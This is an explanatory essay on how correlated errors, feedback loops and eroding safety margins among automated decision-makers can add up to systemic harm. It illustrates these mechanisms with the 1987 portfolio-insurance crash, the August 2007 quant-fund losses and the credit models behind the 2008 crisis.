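# How Small Risks from Many Automated Decision-Makers Can Add Up to Systemic Harm

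## How small risks from many automated decisions add up

An automated decision-maker is a rule, model or AI agent whose output takes effect without a person deciding each case. Examples include a protective relay that disconnects an overloaded power line, a credit model that turns down a loan, a program that sells shares when their price falls, and an AI agent that places orders. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. Most mistakes these decision-makers make are small, such as putting a line out of service for an hour or refusing a loan to an applicant who should have had it. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a grid, stops doing its job, as distinct from the failure of one part. Many risks that look tolerable one at a time can together produce systemic risk, even when nobody has made a large mistake.

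The concept of systemic risk comes from banking. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s through the crisis of 2008 to current European law on AI. Among the definitions they collect, Kaufman and Scott's refers to the breakdown of an entire system and leaves open how it comes about, whereas Schwarcz's specifies that some event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The broader definition is more useful for automated decisions because a chain of losses is only one way they can go wrong together.

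In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) gave governments a working definition of a systemic event in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*. They defined it as a disruption to the flow of financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. A collapse in share prices does not count unless it also interrupts a service such as lending, however many people it makes poorer. So harm can be very large without being systemic. If a welfare office's software wrongly refuses ten thousand claims, the system has failed in this sense only once claimants in general can no longer count on a correct and timely decision.

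### What "tolerable" means to a firm that tests its own model

Banks have the most developed routine for this kind of testing. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced advice that dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. A bank ranks each model by its purpose and how much business depends on it. It tests the important ones before use, then compares their outputs with actual outcomes. If the errors stay outside the bank's own thresholds, it considers adjusting or rebuilding the model. "Individually tolerable" therefore has a fairly exact meaning, which is that the errors fall within limits the bank set with its own losses in mind.

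That standard is sensible within its scope. The regulators advise banks to look at risk "in aggregate", including the risk that several models rest on the same assumptions, data or methods, but only across a bank's own models. Ten banks could buy the same credit model from the same vendor, test it honestly, and each correctly conclude that it could tolerate the errors. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI and simple deterministic rules, so it covers only some of the automated decision-makers a bank may run.

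The gap comes from incentives as much as from method. The IMF, BIS and FSB write that every financial institution has an incentive to manage its own balance of risk and return, but no comparable incentive to manage how its choices affect the system. They add that a cluster of small institutions can be significant as a group because its members fall into distress at the same time.

### Errors that add up and errors that coincide

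Small risks can grow into large harm in four ways: plain summation, common-cause failure, feedback or cascade, and the slow erosion of safety margins. The last three closely resemble risks studied in finance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard list of these: contagion, common exposure, and imbalances that build up over time and unwind abruptly. Plain summation is not on that list because separate losses can accumulate for a long time without damaging the system that produced them.

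Suppose that automated decision-makers make a million decisions a day and get one in 10,000 wrong. About 100 people a day then receive a wrong decision, or 36,500 a year. If the errors are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10, so nearly every day brings between 70 and 130 errors. An organisation can plan for that by staffing an appeals office to handle 130 cases a day. An office that can handle only 80 falls behind by about 20 cases a day, and after a year it has a backlog of 7,300, or three months' work. By then the accumulated errors have harmed the appeals system as well as the people who received wrong decisions.

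Suppose the number of decisions and the error rate stay the same, but every error comes from one shared cause, such as a corrupt data file that all the decision-makers read. On 9,999 days out of 10,000, nothing goes wrong. About once in 27 years, all million decisions are wrong on the same day. The average is still 100 errors a day, but the standard deviation has risen from about 10 to about 10,000. This is called common-cause failure, in which many decision-makers go wrong together because they share a rule, model, data source or supplier. Ordinary testing can easily miss it. A firm that watched such a system for a full year would have a 96% chance of seeing no errors, so the system would probably test better than one with independent errors, even though it is more dangerous.

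Even when the average number of errors is the same, errors with a shared cause can do more harm than independent ones, because they happen together and harm is rarely proportional to the number of errors. An appeals office that can review 130 cases a day would need 21 years to work through a million. An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can go to another, unless all of them refuse at the same time. The case for worrying about common causes depends on limits like these, and it is weak where a system is unlikely to reach one. If a million wrong decisions did a million times the damage of one, shared and independent causes would do equal harm in the long run, and a shared cause would even have an advantage, since one repair fixes every copy.

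In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) examined 14 years of power line outage records from a large North American utility. If lines failed independently, at the recorded rate of 368 initial failures a year, a second line would go out within about three minutes of the first at most 0.2% of the time. In the records, two lines went out together in 8.4% of cases, about forty times as often. More than half of those pairs shared one end point, compared with 2% of randomly chosen pairs. One likely reason is that some substations are designed so that automatic breakers disconnect two lines for a single fault.

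Most populations of decision-makers lie somewhere between full independence and a single shared cause. To see what partial sharing does, let there be N of them. Give each one's error the same variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the sum contains N terms of size σ², one for each decision-maker, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

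[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term divided by N shrinks as the number of decision-makers grows, but ρσ² does not depend on N. It is the correlation floor, the part of the combined error that remains however many decision-makers there are.

Even a modest correlation sets a high floor on the variance of the average. With ρ = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the variance is 0.0008σ² + 0.2σ², or 0.2008σ². About five independent decision-makers (1/0.2008 = 4.98) would give the same variance as these thousand correlated ones. Ten decision-makers with this correlation are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to fewer than five, because the limit is 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a similar correlation, 0.21, among ten AI judges.

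The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, and it measures the spread of an average, not the chance of a disaster. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of models shares a blind spot, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Correlation can also change over time. In the example of the corrupt file, quiet days have no errors, so a sample of them can't be used to estimate how correlated the errors would be.

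Still, the formula shows why good testing by each firm does not solve the problem. Testing one model more thoroughly gives a better estimate of σ² but no information about ρ, which exists only between models, often ones that belong to different firms. Ross and colleagues conclude that a model could score at the top of every standard evaluation and still contribute a large floor to each system it joins.

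### Effects that set off further effects

So far, the decision-makers have affected only the people they decide about. They can also affect one another through feedback and cascades, which follow the same arithmetic. In feedback, decisions change the conditions that trigger further decisions of the same kind. If a price falls, for example, programs that sell when prices fall will push it down further. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure increases the load or stress on other parts, as when a power line fails and its current shifts to nearby lines.

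Let S be the initial shock and k the share of each effect that the system passes on. The shock causes a further effect of kS, that one causes k²S, and so on:

T = S + kS + k²S + k³S + …

Everything after the first term is k times the whole series, so T = S + kT, which gives T = S/(1 − k). The total effect is twice the initial shock when k = 0.5, ten times when k = 0.9, and a hundred times when k = 0.99. When k is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the total keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, such as sellers running out of things to sell.

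The result of this formula grows unevenly as k increases. Suppose k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 a year as more firms install programs that react to one another.

| Year | k | Total effect of a shock of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 49 | 0.99 | 100 |

In the first year, the total rises from 2 to 2.04, a change that ordinary variation in shocks would hide. Between years 48 and 49, the same small step raises it from 50 to 100, even though no firm has done anything unusual and the last program added is no worse than the first.

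Another reason a rise in k can go unnoticed is that people observe the total but seldom observe the shock and the feedback separately. A busy day may result from a lot of news or from strong reactions to a little news. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) makes the mathematical case that the overall rate of events is not enough to tell the two apart, so an analyst needs the timing of each event relative to earlier ones.

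Researchers have nonetheless tried to measure k in markets. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract using a model in which each price change temporarily raises the chance of another. The model's branching ratio, which is the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers, corresponds to k. They estimated that the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones rose from about 30% in 1998 to over 70% from 2007, which would raise the multiplier from 1.4 to more than 3.3. They attributed part of this feedback to automated trading.

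Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011 rather than rising. They argued that the windows of 30 minutes or less used by Filimonov and Sornette missed slow reactions, and that more reactions fell inside those windows as trading sped up. To check, they applied the earlier method to artificial data with the ratio fixed at 1, and obtained a ratio below 1 that rose year after year.

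Their own figure is also open to doubt. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that a fitted value of exactly 1 usually indicates a poor model or changing conditions, and only rarely a market close to instability. If the ratio really has been near 1 for decades, a value near 1 is not enough to signal danger. The ratio also counts price changes regardless of their size or direction, so ten times as many changes need not mean a fall ten times as deep. The formula is sound, but nobody can reliably measure k for a working market.

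In the power grid records that Dobson and colleagues studied, each outage led to an average of 0.28 further outages, and 84% of episodes ended with the initial failures. The average was 0.13 in episodes without bad weather and 0.55 in episodes with it. Part of that gap is probably because a storm can bring down several lines independently, and the method counts any outage that follows another within an hour as a further outage. Even so, an operator who relied on the calm-weather figure would badly underestimate how far outages spread in a storm.

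### Vulnerability that grows before any harm appears

A safety margin is the spare capacity, capital, time or attention that lets a system absorb a shock. Margins are easy to erode because they go unused on most days. Imagine a network with 20% spare capacity whose worst surge each year uses 8%. Planning software removes one percentage point of the spare capacity after every year without a shortage. For thirteen years there is no shortage, and each cut looks justified. In the fourteenth year the spare capacity is down to 7%, and the network fails under the same 8% surge it absorbed in earlier years.

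Financial margins can wear away in a similar way. *AI and systemic risk* (2025), by the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, describes a boom in which complacent investors accept less reward for risk, asset prices rise, collateral gains value and borrowing becomes easier. In a bust the process reverses, and everyone tries to cut debt at once. The advisers expect that AI that outperforms people in good times could add to this, because users would trust it more and take more risk. Attention is also a margin, and a person who has approved a thousand correct recommendations may not check the next one carefully.

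The routes can also reinforce one another. If a shared fault makes the initial shock ten times as large and thin margins raise k from 0.5 to 0.9, the total effect is fifty times as large.

A vulnerability that builds up gradually is different from gradual harm. A hundred wrong refusals a day are gradual harm, because there are victims from the start and anyone who counts them can see the total grow. The network that trims its spare capacity does no harm for thirteen years, and then fails in an afternoon. A record without accidents is therefore good evidence against gradual harm but poor evidence against a growing vulnerability. Detecting the vulnerability means monitoring the margin, the correlation and k. A sudden failure can also have causes that built up slowly, and the accumulative risk hypothesis (the claim that accumulated AI harms could end in civilisational collapse) depends on this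 point.

Correlation, feedback and spare capacity are hard to measure while a system is working, and researchers cannot make a real market or power grid fail as an experiment. They therefore study past failures, whose records can show which decisions coincided, what those decisions triggered and how much spare capacity was left.

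## Funds that sold by similar rules in October 1987 and August 2007

The US stock market crash of October 1987 left unusually full records of who sold, how much and when. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day fall (Bernhardt and Eckblad, *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). A large share of the selling came from institutions that used the same strategy, portfolio insurance. In August 2007 another group of funds lost money together for three days, apparently because they held similar shares and had to sell them at the same time.

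### A rule for selling as prices fall

Portfolio insurance is a trading rule that moves a fund's money from shares into cash as share prices fall, and back into shares as they rise. The aim is to gain from a rising market without letting the fund's value drop below a chosen floor. In the 1980s, specialist firms used models from options theory to work out how much a client should hold in shares at each level of the market. A simpler version of the rule behaves in much the same way.

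A manager might want a fund worth 100 never to fall below 80. The difference of 20 is the fund's cushion, and the rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares. The fund therefore starts with 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the whole fund 94. The cushion has shrunk to 14, and three times 14 is 42, so the fund must sell shares worth 12. After another 10% fall, it must sell a further 8.4. The fund holds fewer shares as it nears its floor, so it loses less money with each further 10% fall.

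The protection works only if the fund can sell in time. If prices dropped by more than a third before the fund could trade, its shares would be worth less than 40 and it would be below its floor. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Abken pointed out that portfolio insurance differs from other hedges because it requires continuous adjustment, and that this did not work perfectly on 19 October.

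A single small fund can sell 12 without anyone noticing. Suppose that many funds follow the rule, and that when each sells 12, their combined sales push prices down by another 10%. Smaller sales push prices down proportionally less.

| Round | Fall in this round | Sale by each fund | Total fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.4 | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | 4.1 | 24.7% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.6 | 27.3% |
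| 5 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 28.2% |

The total fall settles at about 29% because the funds have fewer shares to sell in each round. Each fund ends up with about 86.5, comfortably above its floor. Every manager could truthfully report that the insurance had worked, although the market had fallen nearly three times as far as in the first shock. If the first sales had moved prices by 4% instead of 10%, the total fall would have been about 15%. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on how far a given amount of selling moves the price, and most of the argument about 1987 is over how large that effect was.

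### The crash of 19 October 1987

President Reagan appointed the Brady Commission, formally the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), to investigate the crash. Its staff, working from records of individual trades, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, after growing more than fourfold during 1987. They also found that pension funds that adopted the strategy had typically bought more shares during the boom because they thought they could sell quickly if prices fell. The strategy had therefore reduced the safety margin even before it triggered any sales.

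The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than expected and members of Congress proposed removing tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down by about 10%. Under a typical portfolio insurance model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its shares after such a fall, so the insured funds should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told its client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

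Other traders understood the rule well enough to know that the insurers had fallen behind and would sell more. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

Portfolio insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because futures were cheaper and quicker to trade than hundreds of separate shares. The selling spread to the shares through index arbitrage, in which traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. on Monday, insurers sold about $1.3 billion in futures and about $900 million in shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. After that, delays in the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system made arbitrage risky, and many arbitrageurs stopped. With fewer buyers, futures fell far below the price of the shares, which discouraged people from buying shares too. The Dow lost almost 300 points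 in the last hour and a quarter.

Over the whole day, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion in futures, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of total sales of just under $21 billion. These amounts were large, but the Task Force called them a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas required.

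Falling prices also drained cash from the market through margin, the collateral that futures traders post and must add to when they lose money. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that margin calls were about ten times their usual size, and that the exchange collected from the losers well before it paid the winners. Two New York investment banks waited until late Tuesday afternoon to receive about $1.5 billion. The Federal Reserve announced on Tuesday morning that it was ready to supply cash, and its officials urged large banks by telephone to keep lending to securities firms.

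No clearinghouse or major investment bank defaulted in the October 1987 crash. Congress's auditors, the GAO (1988), noted that the Dow ended 1987 higher than it began, but that one more day of such falls might have massively disrupted the US financial system. The crash was therefore probably a near miss and not a systemic event.

### How much of the fall the rule explains

The idea that insurers' sales lowered prices and so led to more sales became known as the cascade theory. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calls it perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. Many economists doubted it from the start, mainly because the insurers had sold so little.

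Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) collect these doubts in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, calculated that insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of the US market, and asked how the sale of one share in 500 could lower prices by 20%. Earlier studies had suggested that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers its price by 1% at most. By that standard, the insurers' sales over all the days of the crash, about 0.63% of the market, should have lowered prices by at most about 0.63%, but prices fell by 32%.

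Another objection is that markets fell around the world, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Some of that fall was a delayed reaction to Friday, when the Dow lost nearly 5% while a storm kept the London market closed. Tokyo fell only 2.5% on Monday, and both markets fell just under 15% the following night, after New York's crash. The foreign falls are good evidence that a market can drop very fast with little portfolio insurance of its own, but weaker evidence that New York would have fallen as far without it, since traders in London and Tokyo were reacting to New York.

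US authorities also disagreed about how much futures trading contributed to the fall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, found that the trading patterns in its data did not fit a cascade. In its final report, the CFTC (1988) argued that the cascade theory describes at most a brief realignment between futures and share prices, which results from a change in the general price level rather than causing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, judged that futures and the strategies built on them were not the sole cause of the fall but had significantly accelerated and worsened it.

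The economist Robert Shiller questioned whether portfolio insurance had changed anyone's behaviour, since investors had been selling into falling markets long before the theory existed. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey taken just after the crash, in which 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to limit losses. About half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the few days before the 1987 crash. Shiller suggested that investors were already inclined to treat a sharp fall as the start of a crash, and that this mood may also explain why portfolio insurance was so popular.

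However, a survey of this kind counts investors, not the money they control. Three portfolio insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of futures sales on the Monday alone, so a small group could have a large effect. Shiller's more general point is harder to dismiss: some of the clients would have sold anyway, so not all of the clients' sales can count as an effect of the rule.

#### Why a little selling might move prices a long way

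Leland later co-wrote one of the best answers to his own objection, *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990). In its model, investors learn from prices as well as from news. Suppose a buyer thinks a share is worth 100 and sees it fall to 90. If she knows that the sellers are following a mechanical rule, she sees a bargain and buys. If she doesn't know why they are selling, she may suspect that they know something bad about the company, lower her own estimate to 90, and stay out. Hidden selling therefore keeps away the buyers who would normally stop a fall, so in this model a crash can occur even when relatively few investors follow a hedging rule.

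In 1987, the rule behind portfolio insurance was no secret, but other investors did not know how many sell orders were still to come. On 12 October, a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Carlson notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission's report on the crash found that other investors could not accurately gauge how much selling the models called for, which may have made them less willing to buy.

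Kyle and Obizhaeva reach a similar conclusion about prices by a different argument. They measure time in each market by the pace of its trading, and estimate that this "business time" runs about 225 times faster in the US stock market as a whole than in a typical individual share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of daily volume in a single company every day for 225 days. They estimate price impact from about 400,000 orders in individual shares between 2001 and 2005, scale it up to the whole market, and apply it to the insurers' sales in 1987. This predicts a fall of about 17%, roughly half the actual fall.

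A rough calculation shows how much the feedback depends on which estimate of price impact is right. The fund in the example sells 2% of its original shareholding for each 1% that prices fall, and insured funds held 2% to 3% of the US market. A 1% fall would therefore lead them to sell about 0.05% of all US shares. On the conventional estimate, those sales would lower prices by only a further 0.05%. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, the same sales would move prices about 27 times as far, a further fall of between 1% and 1.5%. The selling and price falls would then continue until the funds ran short of shares to sell. In practice the insurers fell far behind on the sales their models prescribed, which must have weakened the feedback.

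The 17% figure is uncertain, though. The same method predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of 1929, when prices fell by 25%, and a fall of 6% for a large sale three days after the 1987 crash, when futures fell by 22%. Portfolio insurance probably made a serious decline much worse, but nobody has established whether it caused a quarter of the fall, half of it or more.

### The losses of August 2007

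In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost large sums within days. They were quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, and many were market-neutral. A market-neutral fund buys some shares and sells short an equal value of others, borrowing and selling them to profit if their prices fall. A rise or fall in the whole market should therefore have little effect on it. Press reports put the funds' losses for the month to date at 5% to 30%.

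The funds do not publish their trades. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type and looked at how it would have performed. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, on the expectation that some of the difference will reverse. If N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is yesterday's return on share i and Rₘ is the average return, the weight on share i is:

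wᵢ = −(1/N)(Rᵢ − Rₘ)

On a day when the average share rose by 1%, a share that fell by 2% gets a weight of +3%/N, and one that rose by 4% gets −3%/N. The weights add up to zero, so the strategy is market-neutral.

Khandani and Lo tested the strategy on US shares from 1995 onwards. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, as investors put more money into the same opportunities. Funds could borrow more to keep up their returns. To match the 1998 return in 2006, a fund would have needed about $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, compared with $2 in 1998.

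| Date in August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, a fund that had 100 on Monday night would have had about 75 by Thursday night and 93 by Friday night. A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening would have stayed at about 75. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, then fell by nearly 3% on Thursday.

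#### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed out a market-neutral portfolio. It may have needed cash to cover losses on subprime mortgages, or wanted to cut its risk. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed theirs up. Any fund with similar positions lost money on both its holdings and its short positions. Some of these funds then reduced their positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

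Borrowing makes this kind of forced selling hard to avoid. A fund with capital of 100 and a leverage limit of 8:1 can hold positions worth 800. If it loses 5, its remaining 95 supports only 760, so it must close positions worth about 40. This is essentially the arithmetic of portfolio insurance, with the fund's whole capital as the cushion and a multiple of eight instead of three. Lenders' limits therefore committed the managers of 2007 to something very like portfolio insurance, even though they had not bought it.

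The funds held similar positions partly because their managers searched the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also controlled their risks with the same few commercial models, sold by firms such as MSCI Barra and Northfield. Funds that had no dealings with one another could therefore end up with overlapping portfolios, which is known as crowding.

This account is inferred, since Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades. They call their hypotheses tentative and ask readers to be sceptical. The 8:1 ratio is also an estimate of what funds would have needed, not a record of what they borrowed. The best evidence for a forced sale is Friday's rebound, because a real change in what the companies were worth is unlikely to have reversed within a day. The simulated losses also support this explanation, since the heaviest were mostly in medium-sized companies, where such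 strategies are most practical to run, but neither fact identifies a seller. Kyle and Obizhaeva left August 2007 out of their study of crashes because no data exist on the size of the sales.

In a follow-up study using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs of two unwinds, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. The second came a day before the large losses in their first simulation. They also concluded that from 8 August, many of the traders who normally buy when others need to sell withdrew their money. If so, the losses came from the shrinking number of buyers as well as from the sales.

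### What the funds knew about one another

In 1987 the shared rule was public. Newspapers had described the danger, and competing traders could estimate roughly what the portfolio insurers would do next. This did not prevent the crash and may have made its start worse, since the traders who understood the rule best had a reason to sell first. It would have been more useful if traders had also known the size of the orders. Khandani and Lo describe sunshine trading, in which a seller announces a large sale in advance so that buyers know it does not reflect bad news.

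In 2007 the funds did not know how alike their holdings were, and they could not have found out from their own positions and past returns. Testing against an earlier crisis could also have misled them. Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on August and September 1998, when Russia's default on its debt ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and found no sign of stress. A manager who relied on that test would have concluded that the strategy was safe. It held up in 1998 because fewer funds were using it than in 2007, and with less borrowed money.

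The overlap also explains why the losses looked impossible to those who suffered them. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that extreme should almost never happen, so the estimates of normal variation probably came from years in which no large competitor had been forced to sell.

Reducing crowding does not always make a market more stable. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) simulated funds that borrow to buy overlapping sets of shares. They found that more overlap made the system more stable in some circumstances. The effect depended on how the funds managed their borrowing and which funds held which shares, so average similarity alone would not be enough to tell a dangerous market from a safe one.

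Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, call August 2007 the closest documented case of the crowding they expect among AI trading agents trained on the same public data. In their simulation of two such agents, crowding raised the risk of joint losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are synthetic, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The comparison with 2007 is still reasonable, because those funds became similar through shared data and tools, without any contact.

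## Credit models and the crisis of 2008

Between 1997 and 2006, US lenders made many more subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with recent credit problems such as missed payments, and sold most of them to investors. Losses on these mortgages may have set off the selling of August 2007. From that summer, rising defaults destroyed much of the value of the securities built from the loans, and an index linked to subprime securities with the top credit rating fell by about 45% in eight months. By the autumn of 2008 the global banking system was close to collapse. Banks cut their lending to one another and to customers, which made this a systemic event, whereas the crash of 1987 probably was not one.

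The vulnerability grew for about a decade before most people noticed any harm. Credit models contributed to it at several points, from the approval of individual loans to the limits on what a bank's traders could hold.

### How a model's output became a decision

The FICO credit score, widely used by US lenders, ranks borrowers by their chance of missing a payment or worse over the next two years. It reflects a person's credit history but leaves out income and savings. Automated underwriting software combines the score with other recorded facts, such as the loan's size relative to the house's value, and either approves the application or refers it to a person. Lenders also followed rules of thumb, and *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites research by Keys and others on one that helped subprime lending grow faster among borrowers with scores above 620.

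Lenders then sold the loans in bulk, which is called securitisation. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the income from them into slices, or tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the highest only after all the others are wiped out. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's used statistical models to grade each tranche, with AAA for the safest. Regulations or their own mandates barred many investment managers from buying securities below a certain grade, so a tranche's rating largely determined who could buy it.

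Banks also set limits on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. When a trading desk's estimated value at risk rises above its limit, the desk has to sell or hedge.

People still approved many of these decisions, so only some were automated in the strict sense. But a loan officer who follows a cut-off, or a fund manager who may buy only AAA securities, adds little to the model's output.

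### How correlation changes the risk of a pool

The buyer of a high tranche needs to know how likely it is that many loans in the pool will default together. Gaussian copula models estimate the probability of each level of loss on a pool of loans or bonds. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace their history through documents and 114 interviews. The simplest version gives each borrower a measure of financial health, X:

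X = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults when X falls below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time. Any two borrowers' values of X have correlation ρ.

In a very large pool, the borrowers' own luck averages out, and the share of loans that default depends only on the economy:

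Share in default = Φ[(−1.645 − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. With ρ at 0.1, more than 20% of the loans default only if M falls below −2.68, which has a probability of about 0.4%. With ρ at 0.3, M only has to fall below −1.72, which has a probability of about 4.3%. The average default rate is 5% in both cases. Adding more loans does not remove the risk of such large losses, because all the loans depend on the same economy, which sets a correlation floor. If defaults were independent, a pool of 1,000 loans would practically never have more than 200 defaults.

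The result is just as sensitive to the default probability. The table gives the chance that more than 20% of a large pool defaults.

| Default probability of each loan | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 22.6% | 27.2% |

An analyst who assumed 5% and 0.1 when the truth was 10% and 0.3 would underestimate the risk nearly fortyfold.

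Banks then gathered middling tranches from many mortgage pools into a new pool and divided that into tranches as well, creating a type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, report that the rating agencies had separate groups for mortgage securities and CDOs, and that the CDO group treated the new product much like a pool of company debt. Standard & Poor's released CDO software in November 2001 that set the correlation between two subprime mortgage securities at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. The agencies had little data from which to estimate this correlation.

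A simplified example shows why that was dangerous. Suppose there are many tranches, each from a different large pool of loans and each worthless if more than 20% of its loans default. If each loan has a 5% chance of default and the correlation between loans is 0.3, each tranche has a 4.3% chance of failing. If the correlation between tranches is also 0.3, the chance that more than half of them fail is about 0.09%. But if the same economy drives every pool, the tranches all fail in the same bad years, and the chance is 4.3%, or fifty times as high. Real pools differed in their borrowers and locations, so the actual chance was somewhere in between. However, pooling the loans had already averaged out individual bad luck, so the risk left in the tranches was mostly shared.

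MacKenzie and Spears put the losses on CDOs of this kind at $34 billion for Citigroup, $33 billion for the insurer AIG, $26 billion for Merrill Lynch and $22 billion for UBS.

### Lenders who stopped asking questions

The default probabilities were also wrong, and Rajan and colleagues offer an explanation. What they call hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, is easy to record and check. Soft information is difficult to prove to anyone else, such as a suspicion that the borrower will soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to gather soft information. If it sells them, investors pay according to the hard information alone, so gathering the rest costs the lender money and earns it nothing.

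The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on these loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same credit score, especially a low one. One would expect both changes in interest rates if lenders were relying less on their own judgement.

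To test the effect on forecasts, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation to predict default within two years. They then applied it unchanged to loans from 2001 to 2006. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default, but 13.9% did. The gap was wider for later loans. The table gives the average shortfall in predicted defaults, in percentage points.

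| Version of the model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year with new data | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The last row is a demanding test because it gives the model two years of future house prices, which no forecaster had. Falling prices clearly mattered, but about half of the refitted model's error remained. Falling prices also cannot explain the 2004 errors, because the national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

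The pattern of errors supports the explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom soft information is most useful. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little documentation. When the researchers used the same method to forecast defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation, the average error was close to zero.

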